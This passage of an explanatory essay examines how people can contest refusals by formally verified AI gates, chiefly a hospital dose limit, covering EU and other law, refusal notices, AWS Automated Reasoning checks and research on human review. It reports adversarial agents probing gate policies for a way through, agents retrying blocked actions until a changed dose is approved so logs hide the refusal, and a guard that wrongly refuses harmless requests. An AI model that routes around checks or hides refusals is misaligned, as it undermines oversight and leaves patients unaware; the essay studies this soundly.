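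A similar gap affects the researcher's client, whose server stays untested, and the employees of a company that cannot borrow. The GDPR does not protect companies, so the company may also have no right to human review, although its owner might if the bank used the owner's personal credit history. When the doctor's order is refused, the right to contest the decision belongs to the patient, because the decision concerns the patient's treatment.

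Sometimes a refusal depends on two people's data. Suppose the specification also limits how much of drug X the ward may dispense in a day, and the gate refuses one patient's order because another patient has already received most of that amount. The refused patient's order went into the calculation, so that patient can probably use Article 22. But the full reason for the refusal includes the other patient's treatment, which the hospital must keep confidential.

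### When an upstream score is the decision

Operators rarely build every component themselves, and a supplier can argue that it only provided information. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, made this argument after a bank received a negative assessment from it and refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ. When OQ asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

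In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the borrower could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

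The ruling should matter when a gate depends on an outside supplier. Suppose a company checks a hospital's orders remotely and returns "allow" or "refuse", and the hospital always obeys. The hospital then draws on the verdict about as strongly as it can, so the verdict may also be a decision by the supplier. The patient could then ask the supplier for an explanation, which would help because the supplier is likely to hold the verifier's logs. Similarly, if a bank's specification requires a credit score of at least 600, a score of 590 makes the gate refuse the applicant, and the credit bureau is accountable for that score.

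The analogy is limited because SCHUFA's score was a prediction about one person, while a verifier's verdict concerns an action, although the verdict may depend on that person's data. The analogy is weaker still for the company that builds a general model of how kidneys clear the drug. The company has made an assumption that affects thousands of patients but has not processed data about this one, so it has probably not taken a decision about the patient in the Court's sense.

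### What the operator must explain

The GDPR also gives people a right of access to their data, which for an Article 22 decision includes "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet objected that this was a trade secret.

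According to the Court, the company must explain to the person the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

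A hospital therefore could not explain a refusal just by giving the patient a proof certificate or the solver's output. "Your order was for 120 mg and the limit is 90 mg a day" would be much better. The Court also suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, but this would add little here, because the fact that an order for 90 mg would have passed is weak evidence that the refusal was wrong. The Court did link the right to an explanation with the right to contest, so the patient could argue that the "principles" to be explained include the reason for the 90 mg limit. The judgment does not settle this, because the dispute was about how the company had used the customer's data.

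The Court ruled that a company cannot use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation, but that the customer does not automatically get to see everything. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The same procedure applies when the explanation would reveal data about other people, such as the patients who share a ward's daily supply. A supplier that wants to keep its world model secret would have to show it to the authority or a court, even if the patient never sees it.

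This procedure takes time. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information. The explanation would come too late for the patient's first order, but it could still help with later ones.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and technology. It would have rewritten the opening of Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under the same three exceptions. It would also have made the contract exception easier to use. At present, a bank whose staff could easily decide on loans may struggle to show that automation is necessary for the contract. Under the proposal, it would not have mattered that a human could make the decision.

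The rights in Article 22(3) would have stayed, so the loan applicant could still have asked for human review. The change would mostly have let more operators automate the first decision. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards and describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken it.

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council seems to have moved away from the Commission's version early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the change to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. The Council of the EU's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returned to the subject in recital 38, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the binding articles. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency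 of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that the recital now described a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The recital also addressed the contract exception, but a recital in a working draft is weak evidence of the final article's content.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes how it would affect the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, and SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, gives a similar account. Neither mentions Article 22. The Council may have left the article alone, or it may have made a small change to the contract exception that a short summary could omit. For now, an operator should not design a gate that relies on the contract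 exception becoming easier to use.

Under the Council's position, an organisation could treat a request for access as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The example is somebody who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This rule could affect people who want to find out about a refusal. A patient who asks after every refused order would also send near-identical requests, but for a legitimate reason, and the hospital would have to prove otherwise.

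None of this was law on 10 November 2026, when Lewis Silkin published its briefing, and Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects one in February. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Those safeguards may not last, since members have tabled many amendments. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and cookie rules for its *Ranking*. EU leaders want to finish the reform by the end of 2027, and the existing Article 22 applies until any change takes effect.

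### Rights under other laws

The United Kingdom loosened its version on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. The new articles permit most automated decisions with significant effects, as long as the operator informs people, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that a British operator can rely on its own legitimate interests, whereas an EU operator needs a contract, legal authorisation or consent. The loan gate is therefore easier to run in the UK, and the applicant can still get a human review. The pharmacy would gain much less, because stricter conditions remain for health data.

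The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a broader right. A borrower can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. A bank therefore cannot avoid the review by involving a member of staff in the first decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision with serious effects on certain high-risk AI systems. It does not require a solely automated decision or the use of the person's data, so it avoids two of the difficulties with Article 22. But it gives no right to a new decision. It covers systems that assess creditworthiness but excludes critical infrastructure, so it would not help the households behind the substation either. A pharmacy agent would probably fall outside it as well, because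 the Act deals with medical devices under a separate list. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little to apply to before then.

The Digital Services Act, which covers online services in the EU, is much more detailed about appeals. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' content must give reasons when it removes or restricts a post or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. Article 20 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to accept complaints for at least six months and forbids them to decide those complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision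 does not bind the platform. Someone who reported a post can also use both procedures if the platform leaves it up. However, these rules do not apply to a pharmacy gate, because it is not an online platform, or to a chatbot that declines to write code, because it has not removed anything the researcher posted.

From 1 January 2027, businesses under California's privacy law must generally let consumers opt out of automated technology that replaces human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, work and healthcare. A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output and has authority to overturn the decision. Consumers therefore cannot insist on an appeal if the business prefers to offer the opt-out. Opting out of a safety gate would also be a strange remedy, since the hospital would have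 to dispense the drug without the check or have a human do the checking. The rules may not apply to either the loan or the pharmacy case, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders and hospitals hold under other statutes.

### What a right to contest can guarantee

Laws that grant a right to contest can differ greatly in what they give people. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose such a right for the United States and compare existing ones by how much of the procedure the law fixes in advance. Some laws set out each step and deadline, while others state a general standard and leave the details to the organisation. They also compare whether the law grants only a procedure or also defines the grounds on which a person is entitled to win.

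Article 22(3) of the GDPR sets a loose procedural standard. A hospital could meet it with a telephone line to a pharmacist or with a formal hearing, and the article does not define a wrong refusal in either case. The Digital Services Act specifies more of the steps, but the outcome of many disputes still depends on the platform's own terms.

The US Fair Credit Billing Act goes further on both counts. If a cardholder disputes a charge in writing within 60 days, the card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and answer it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The statute lists what counts as a billing error. The cardholder can also withhold the disputed amount during the dispute, which gives the card company a reason to investigate. The patient at the gate is in the opposite position, because the hospital withholds the drug until the dispute ends and a slow review does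 the hospital little harm.

A legislature could write an equally firm rule for dose limits. For example, it could entitle patients to their usual dose within an hour if they can show three months of prescriptions for it, unless a clinician records a medical reason to refuse. This would give the patient on 120 mg far more than Article 22 does. But it would also be another general rule with a numerical threshold, so it would fail someone with an equally good case but only ten weeks of prescriptions.

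## Telling people they were refused, and why

A patient who doesn't know that a gate refused the order can't use even a firm right to the usual dose. To the patient, a refusal looks much like a late pharmacy delivery or a doctor's change of mind. Somebody has to tell the patient what happened, in enough detail for the patient or the doctor to spot a mistake.

### Refusals that users never see

Engineers sometimes have a good reason not to tell users about a refusal. *Sapien* sends denials only to the agent, with the name of the argument that failed and the source code of the check, which often lets the agent find another way. On a benchmark of 108 long tasks, the engine blocked 233 actions, and the agent resolved 84% of them within one retry. Telling the user about every block would have meant about two messages per task, mostly about problems the agent had already solved.

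Retrying is less useful when there is only one way to do what the user wants. On a benchmark of shorter tasks, Sapien blocked 54 actions in 388 runs, but an allowed call followed only 17 of them, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most of the blocks fell on a step the task depended on, such as changing a payment, and the agent then repeated the call or gave up. Some policies were wrong. One checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, when the database had "London Luxury". The user could have corrected the name in seconds, but only the agent had the explanation. Sapien can't make the agent pass it on, because the engine checks tool calls, not the agent's final message.

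Retries can also hide a refusal from anyone who looks only at the result. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses proofs to check an agent's tool calls and to guide a repair step. If a pharmacy agent used such a step to change a refused 120 mg dose to 90 mg, the log would end with an approval.

A sensible rule is to notify people whenever a refusal changes what happens to them, whether the action is blocked, delayed or altered. Most successful retries would then need no message, but the change from 120 mg to 90 mg would need one.

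### Whom to tell and what to record

The ordering software should notify the doctor of a refusal first, within seconds, because the doctor can check for a typing error or prescribe something else. The patient should be told before the dose is due, or at the latest when the nurse brings a smaller one. If the patient is unconscious, the hospital should tell whoever makes the patient's medical decisions. The hospital also needs one person, such as a senior pharmacist, who sees every refusal, since no single doctor would notice that the same limit had blocked orders for five patients in a month.

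The households supplied by a substation are harder to reach. They can see that the power is off but not that a gate stopped the repair. The operator knows which homes these are, so it can message them or mention the refusal on its outage page.

The record should let a reviewer run the same check again months later. For the 120 mg order, the hospital would have to keep the doctor's original words, the formal action, the amount already given and the source of that figure. It would also have to keep the exact versions of the specification, world model and verifier, the time limit, the result, any counterexample, what the pharmacy did instead and whom it told. If the agent retried, the record should link the attempts so that a reviewer doesn't mistake the 90 mg order for what the doctor wanted.

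A reviewer who suspects the software is at fault also needs its history. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for AI that US government agencies use, which would document each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A hospital could keep a similar dossier for its gate, but would still need the record of each case to work out why the gate refused a particular patient.

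### What a verifier can supply as a reason

The simplest reason to give is the counterexample, which for the 120 mg order is *d* = 0 and *a* = 120. Counterexamples are less helpful when the verifier could report many different ones. Take an order for 60 mg and a world model that allows for tablets from home. Any amount above 30 mg at home breaks the limit, so the verifier might report 40 mg, 31 mg or 500 mg. A patient who read "you may have 500 mg at home" would reasonably be puzzled. A clearer reason would be that the order fails unless the patient has at most 30 mg at home.

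An unsatisfiable core is a minimal set of conflicting requirements. They cannot all hold together, but removing any one of them ends the conflict. Suppose the gate also checks for allergies, interactions with other drugs and the ward's daily supply. These have nothing to do with the refusal of 120 mg, so a core leaves them out. One core consists of three conditions:

- the patient has had nothing today (*d* = 0);
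- the order is for 120 mg (*a* = 120);
- the total must not exceed 90 mg (*d* + *a* ≤ 90).

Another core has *d* ≥ 0 in place of *d* = 0, since the amount already taken can't be negative. It is just as small, but the patient learns more from it: the order is over the limit whatever earlier doses are on record. When the gate refuses 60 mg because of a recorded 40 mg dose that a nurse had in fact returned, the recorded 40 mg is in every core, so the patient knows to question it. A hospital therefore shouldn't just print whichever core the solver finds first.

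*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) is about robots that cannot find a plan for what somebody has asked them to do. The paper defines an "excuse" as a small change to the starting facts that would make a plan possible. In one example, a robot has to enter a room behind a locked door, and the key is in another locked room. "The door is unlocked" would be an excuse, but "the robot is already in the room" would not, because it just assumes the goal.

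An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. A good excuse also gets closer to the cause. The robot could unlock the door itself if the key were within reach, so moving the key is a better excuse than changing the door. If there are several good excuses, a perfect one has the lowest cost, based on the cost somebody has assigned to each kind of change.

The 120 mg order has no excuse. Changing the order doesn't count, because the goal is to dispense 120 mg, and the only other fact in the formula, the amount already given, is zero. A patient who appeals therefore has to dispute the rule rather than the facts. The order in the returned-dose case needs only one fact to change, since it passes if the patient has had 30 mg or less today. As with the key, "nobody recorded the return" is a better excuse than "the record is too high", because a nurse can check and correct it.

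Göbelbecker and colleagues tested their method on standard planning problems from which they had deleted facts. A fast search found excuses for most problems within seconds, although some took several minutes, and a search for the optimal excuse often ran past the 30-minute limit. A dose check has far fewer facts to vary, so speed is unlikely to be a problem. The bigger limitation is that the method varies only the facts. They acknowledge that a change in what the robot can do might sometimes explain the failure better, but there are too many possible changes to search.

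A method from hardware design comes closer to explaining a faulty rule. *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2009) starts with a system that meets its specification but does something the designer didn't want. The designer writes down what should have happened, and a tool adds this as a new requirement. If some system could still meet all the requirements, the original specification was incomplete. Otherwise, the tool removes the requirements that don't contribute to the conflict and looks for a single sequence of inputs that no system could handle.

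In the pharmacy, the new requirement would be "dispense 120 mg when a doctor orders it for a patient who tolerates it". It conflicts with the 90 mg limit but not with the rules on allergies and interactions, so the explanation leaves those rules out.

The method can also expose conflicts that an unsatisfiable core would miss. Suppose the specification requires the ward to fill every urgent order and never to dispense more than 500 mg of drug X a day. On a quiet day the ward can do both, so the rules are not contradictory in themselves. But six urgent orders for 90 mg each total 540 mg, and the ward then has to break one of the rules. The sixth patient's dose is ordinary, so a notice about that dose alone would be misleading.

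Könighofer and colleagues removed an average of 85% of the requirements from their test specifications. They had planted the errors themselves, so real specifications may be harder to simplify. They also point out that a conflict may have several resolutions, and that the right one depends on what the designer intended, which no tool can decide.

### The notice

With this material, the hospital could send the patient on 120 mg a message like this.

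> The pharmacy's safety software blocked your dose of drug X at 14:05 today because Dr Lind ordered 120 mg and the software allows at most 90 mg a day. The limit is there to prevent overdoses. The software did not check whether you are used to a higher dose, because the rule does not include that information. Our records show that you have had none of the drug today. Correcting them would not change the result, because 120 mg is over the limit on its own. You can have 90 mg now and still ask for the rest. If you think you should have 120 mg, you can tell your nurse or ring the duty pharmacist on extension 4410. You don't need any documents, but an earlier prescription or the name of the doctor who wrote it would help. Dr Lind has also received this message.

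The numbers come from the record, and the sentence about correcting the records comes from the core with *d* ≥ 0. The people who wrote the specification must supply the reason for the limit. Software should insert the numbers into a template, since a language model writing the message freely might get them wrong.

Caputo gives a similar sample for a refused disability claim, which includes the finding that decided the case and the evidence that would help on appeal. He warns that an explanation should reflect the agency's actual reasons, not a justification written later to discourage appeals. A template that draws on the verifier's log makes this easier to ensure, at least for the part of the decision the verifier made.

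### When the check did not finish

If the verifier ran out of time, it produced neither a counterexample nor a core. Telling the patient that the dose is unsafe would be wrong, and could be harmful, because the doctor might believe it and prescribe a worse drug. *FOL-Proof* (2026), a tool that checks translations from English into logic, abstains whenever a search is incomplete or a comparison is inconclusive, so users don't mistake a timeout for a finding that the translation is wrong. A hospital could likewise tell the patient that the check did not finish.

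> The safety software blocked Dr Lind's order because it could not finish checking the order within its 30-second limit. It did not determine whether the dose is safe for you.

The hospital can often make the notice more useful by naming a test that could get the order approved. Suppose the specification limits the concentration of the drug in the blood, and the verifier divides kidney function into ten bands. It proves the order acceptable in seven of them before time runs out. If a blood test shows that the patient's kidney function falls in one of those seven bands, the existing proofs are enough to approve the order. The notice should therefore mention the test, but the hospital can do this only if the verifier saves its partial results.

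If the verifier produces no partial result, the notice can still state how long the verifier ran and whether the hospital will run it longer.

### Findings from Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that produces formal findings of this sort by comparing a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. Language models translate the conversation into logic, and an SMT solver then checks the result against the rules. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, an employee who works full-time and has been with the company for 18 months asks whether they qualify for parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The rule requires full-time work and more than 12 months with the company, so the answer is valid.

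According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only reports findings, and the customer's application determines what happens next. Users see a finding only if the application's developer shows it to them. The service is therefore not a gate, but its results are a good model for a gate's notices. The last column below applies each result to the pharmacy.

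| Result | Meaning | What comes with it | Pharmacy equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules prove the claim | The supporting rules and a scenario in which the claim is true | An order for 60 mg when the patient has had nothing |
| INVALID | The claim breaks the rules | The rules that it contradicts | The order for 120 mg |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false, depending on missing facts | One scenario of each kind | An order for 60 mg with no record of earlier doses |
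| IMPOSSIBLE | The stated facts contradict each other or the rules, or the rules contradict each other | The conflicting rules, if there are any | A record that lists two different totals for today |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models disagree about the meaning | Up to two readings, and scenarios that show the difference | "120 mg" that could cover one day or two |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input is too long or complicated to process | No rules or scenarios | The unfinished check on kidney function |
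| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text does not fit the policy's variables | No rules or scenarios | "I have taken this dose for years" |

The contradicting rules are the nearest thing here to an unsatisfiable core, although AWS does not promise that the list is minimal. A fail-closed gate would have to refuse on both SATISFIABLE and TOO_COMPLEX, but having SATISFIABLE as a separate result is useful because it indicates a missing fact, which the patient can do something about, rather than a computation that was too slow.

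The service also lists relevant parts of the text that it could not translate. For approvals, this list is a warning. AWS gives the example of a student who wants to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. The request might pass as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. For refusals, the list could show the patient what the check ignored. It would probably include "I have taken this dose for years", which the hospital could use to write the sentence about tolerance in the notice.

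Two other features would help with appeals. Each rule in a finding comes with an identifier and the policy version, and a "fidelity report" traces each rule back to statements in its source document. A patient could use these to find the passage in the hospital's guidelines that led to the 90 mg limit. But AWS recommends logging the rules for audits only when a result is valid. For an invalid result, it advises blocking or rewriting the answer. A hospital that expects appeals needs a log of refusals at least as much as a log of valid results.

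It is difficult to say how often the findings are wrong. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees", but the current documentation limits these to the solver's step and says the translation may contain errors, without giving an error rate. The service does report a confidence score, the share of language models that produced equivalent translations. Agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but models can make the same mistake, so a score of 1.0 does not prove to a patient that the software translated the order correctly.

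People who receive a traceable reason for a refusal may still have been wrongly refused. *PL-Guard* (2026) uses a language model to estimate which facts hold in a conversation and then applies explicit probabilistic rules, so its refusals can be traced to reasons. On one benchmark it reduced unsafe answers to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% when a language model judged the conversation directly, but it wrongly refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 5.2%. PL-Guard does not produce formal proofs, so these rates are weak evidence of how a verifier would perform.

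### How much of the rule to disclose

Showing people the exact rule helps them find errors. A doctor who reads *d* + *a* ≤ 90 can see at once that it leaves out tolerance. But a rule may contain a supplier's trade secrets or, like the ward's daily limit, depend on other patients' treatment. Knowing the rule can also help people get around it.

The risk of evasion depends mainly on where the facts come from. The hospital measures the doses it has already given, so knowing about the 90 mg limit can't help a patient get more. But the hospital may have only the patient's word on whether they have brought tablets from home. Similarly, if a bank publishes that its gate holds transfers above €10,000 for a fraud check, fraudsters will send €9,900.

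*Sapien* provides some evidence that a rule can stop many attacks even when the attacker has read it. Its security tests assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, and they let an adversarial agent read the policy and search for a way through. The policies still ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on the other. Most of the attacks that succeeded relied on things the rules could not judge, such as the wording of a message. *Sapien* did not test the same policies while keeping them secret, so it is unclear how much secrecy would have added.

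Keeping a simple threshold secret also does little to protect it unless the operator restricts the number of attempts. Someone who knows that a limit is a whole number between 1 and 200 mg can find it in eight attempts by halving the range each time.

Full publication has the widest benefits. Doctors and patient groups can find a missing exception before it hurts anyone, and people can challenge the specification as a whole. Publication is also the only possible notice when developers have verified an agent's whole policy in advance, because there is no individual refusal to report. A hospital should probably publish its dose limits and the reasons for them, since they involve few secrets and patients can't do much to evade them.

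Disclosure to the affected person suits a specification that is sensitive as a whole but has harmless parts. An unsatisfiable core can pick out the few conditions that the person needs to see, but each person then sees only a fragment. Someone refused under one condition will not learn that the specification makes an exception for a similar group, which might have been their best argument for a new exception. People can also share what they were shown, so the operator should assume that they will eventually piece the fragments together.

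The most restrictive option is to show the rule only to a reviewer, or to a representative who has promised to keep it confidential. This makes sense for fraud checks and for other patients' data, and EU law already allows something similar for trade secrets. But the person who was refused has the most relevant facts and won't know which ones matter, so the operator should at least tell them what the rule is about. A patient who hears "the ward has reached its daily limit for this drug" learns nothing about any other patient, but can ask whether another ward has some.

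### An interface that also helps with the appeal

Many people who understand a refusal still won't know how to challenge it. Caputo proposes that the interface that explains a decision should also help with the appeal, by showing people which evidence would strengthen their case, when the deadline is and what to do next. He mainly has in mind high-volume, fairly routine government decisions, such as those on disability benefits, where many claimants can't afford a lawyer. He would let the interface explain the process but not advise people on whether to appeal, because such advice could count as practising law without a licence, though he admits that the line between the two is blurry. He reports no trial of the proposal.

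A gate's log would make such an interface easier to build, because the interface could attach the record of the refusal to the appeal. If the patient typed "I have been on 120 mg for years", the interface could explain that the rule ignores tolerance and that a pharmacist can consider it. It could then search the hospital's own files for earlier prescriptions, since a patient in pain may struggle to find them.

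When the patient supplies the facts, explaining a refusal can coach them on what to say. If the interface displays "your order would pass if you had no tablets at home", the patient may say so even if it isn't true. The interface should ask the patient for the relevant facts before it shows the condition.

The hospital would also be running an interface that could reduce the hospital's workload by discouraging challenges. Caputo wants safeguards against manipulation by the agency. As one such safeguard, a hospital could send every challenge to a human, including those the software can't categorize, such as the objection to the 90 mg limit.

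## Designing the review

An appeal to a human does the patient little good if that person can't release the drug, or sees only the order and the limit it exceeded. The hospital has to decide who hears appeals, what information they see and what action they can take. Design research on appeals against algorithms and experiments on how well people catch a computer's mistakes offer some guidance. Almost all of this work concerns statistical systems, so applying it to a formally verified gate takes some guesswork.

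### Contestability as a design requirement

"Contestable AI" is a small field of design research about systems that stay open to dispute throughout their life. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) builds on a framework that Alfrink and other researchers drew from the academic literature in 2022. The framework lists five features that a contestable system should have and describes four kinds of actor. Developers build the system, human controllers run it and can change its decisions, decision subjects are affected by those decisions, and third parties supervise the system or act on a subject's behalf.

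| Feature | What it involves | At the pharmacy gate |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone, such as a second system that checks its decisions | A separate program compares refused orders with past prescriptions and alerts a pharmacist to mismatches |
| Interactive control | Controllers can correct a decision, and people can add missing information | A nurse records that a dose came back unopened, and the check runs again |
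| Explanations | How the decision came about, and why the institution thinks it is right | The notice gives the 90 mg limit and its purpose |
| Human review and intervention requests | An exchange with somebody who can change the decision | The patient rings a pharmacist who can release the dose |
| Tools for scrutiny | Information that lets outsiders examine the whole system | The hospital publishes its dose limits and how many orders each has blocked |

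The safeguard in the first row has to use different information from the gate. A second verifier with the same specification would also find that 120 is more than 90, whereas a program that checks past prescriptions could detect that 120 mg is this patient's usual dose. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in admissions at Virginia Tech, where human essay readers are paired with an AI scoring system and a discrepancy between the two leads to further review. In the pharmacy, the second program should only be able to request a review, because if it could release the drug, the patient's safety would depend on an unproved judgment.

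To judge whether 90 mg is a good limit, outsiders also need statistics such as how many of the refused patients had taken the same dose safely for years.

The actor categories apply less neatly to a gate. "Developers" would include the clinicians who chose the limit, the modellers and the company that supplies the verifier, and a complaint to the wrong one achieves nothing. The households supplied by a substation are also hard to place, because the decision affects them without mentioning them.

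The framework adds six practices for the people who build and run the system. They should assess the likely harms in advance, involve people who disagree with one another in the design, test the system during development, monitor it after deployment, train its users, and let outsiders oversee it. Involving people who disagree could have helped the patient on 120 mg. If the hospital had shown a draft of the limit to a few people with chronic pain, one of them would probably have mentioned tolerance.

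In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) explains why a right to human intervention, such as the one in Article 22, is not enough without this earlier work. It may be unclear which decisions the right covers, people may lack the information they need to use it, and the human who intervenes may bring new biases. Almada concludes that designers should treat contestation as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. The argument is, if anything, stronger for a gate, because a hospital that adds a log later can't recover evidence about earlier refusals.

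These recommendations have had little practical testing, and much of the literature behind the framework is theoretical. Alfrink and colleagues turned the guidance into an infographic and tried it in five workshops with 18 practitioners, who produced ten concept designs. The workshops are reasonable evidence that designers can use the ideas, but concept designs can't show whether people would win the appeals they deserve to win.

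### What affected people want

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-stay visitors. They based the interviews on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed to estimate the probability that a reported home was an illegal holiday rental. Each participant read a fictional letter from their own city that accused them of renting illegally, threatened a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave a telephone number for objections. They then read an information sheet about the system, and the interviewers asked what they would contest and what they needed to know.

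All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet listed how much each feature had contributed to the risk score, such as +3.87 for the street code, but this didn't satisfy them. One participant asked for the concrete reasoning and said, "Don't give me these numbers." Fewer wanted to know how the system worked. Most of those who knew little about AI couldn't see how they would use that information, while those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question how the developers had built the model.

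Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, because they thought a human could handle unusual situations and software would not change its answer. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought a group would have a better chance than one person of successfully challenging the system itself, partly because a group could spot the same error in several cases. They resented having to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would spend appealing a false accusation.

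The participants were well-educated people responding to an imaginary accusation of breaking the law, and Yurrita and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply outside public-sector enforcement. A hospital patient faces no accusation but may be ill and short of time, so patients are probably more likely to share the participants' wish for help with an appeal than their interest in technical details.

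*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that one reason people want a human reviewer is that they expect to influence a human more easily than an algorithm, which would improve their chance of a favourable result. In the paper's online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. If patients could talk a pharmacist into approving any dose, a dose limit would serve no purpose. But patients can also influence a pharmacist by mentioning relevant facts, and telling the pharmacist is the only way to get their tolerance to a drug considered.

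In a larger experiment, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) measured how much people value an appeal compared with other features of a hiring system. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start or an independent audit for bias. Offering an appeal raised the probability that somebody chose a system by 15.6 percentage points. Involving a human in the original decision raised it by 27.2 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

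An appeal was worth about the same to participants whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three points. If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should value them more when errors are common. The researchers interpret the result as consistent with people valuing the procedure partly for its own sake. However, the description said only that a human re-review was available, so participants may have had no idea whether it would help.

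Wang and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Lyons and others, in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who the reviewer was. If patients feel the same way, a hospital with one senior pharmacist on call might do better to let several ordinary pharmacists handle appeals quickly.

But having an appeal does not necessarily make people feel better about a decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on decisions to remove social media content. It compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and no form of appeal improved people's views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their feeling of control. This need not contradict the hiring experiment, because people may prefer a system with an appeal when they are choosing in advance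 and still think a decision against them is unfair.

All these studies measured what people want or how they feel. A kind pharmacist who listens carefully but wrongly upholds a refusal might leave a patient more satisfied than a curt one who releases the drug. A hospital should care about both patient satisfaction and correct decisions, but it can't use a satisfaction survey to find out whether its reviewers are right.

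### Whether reviewers correct errors

Adding a human may well not fix a faulty system. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. Green also argued that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look legitimate, and that agencies should have to produce evidence that the oversight they propose works.

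More recent experiments support some of this pessimism. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which the AI system had low confidence. On the 46 that the AI had answered correctly, one form of AI assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. On the 76 that it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance. The assistance therefore didn't clearly help people where the AI was wrong, and those are the cases an appeal is meant to find.

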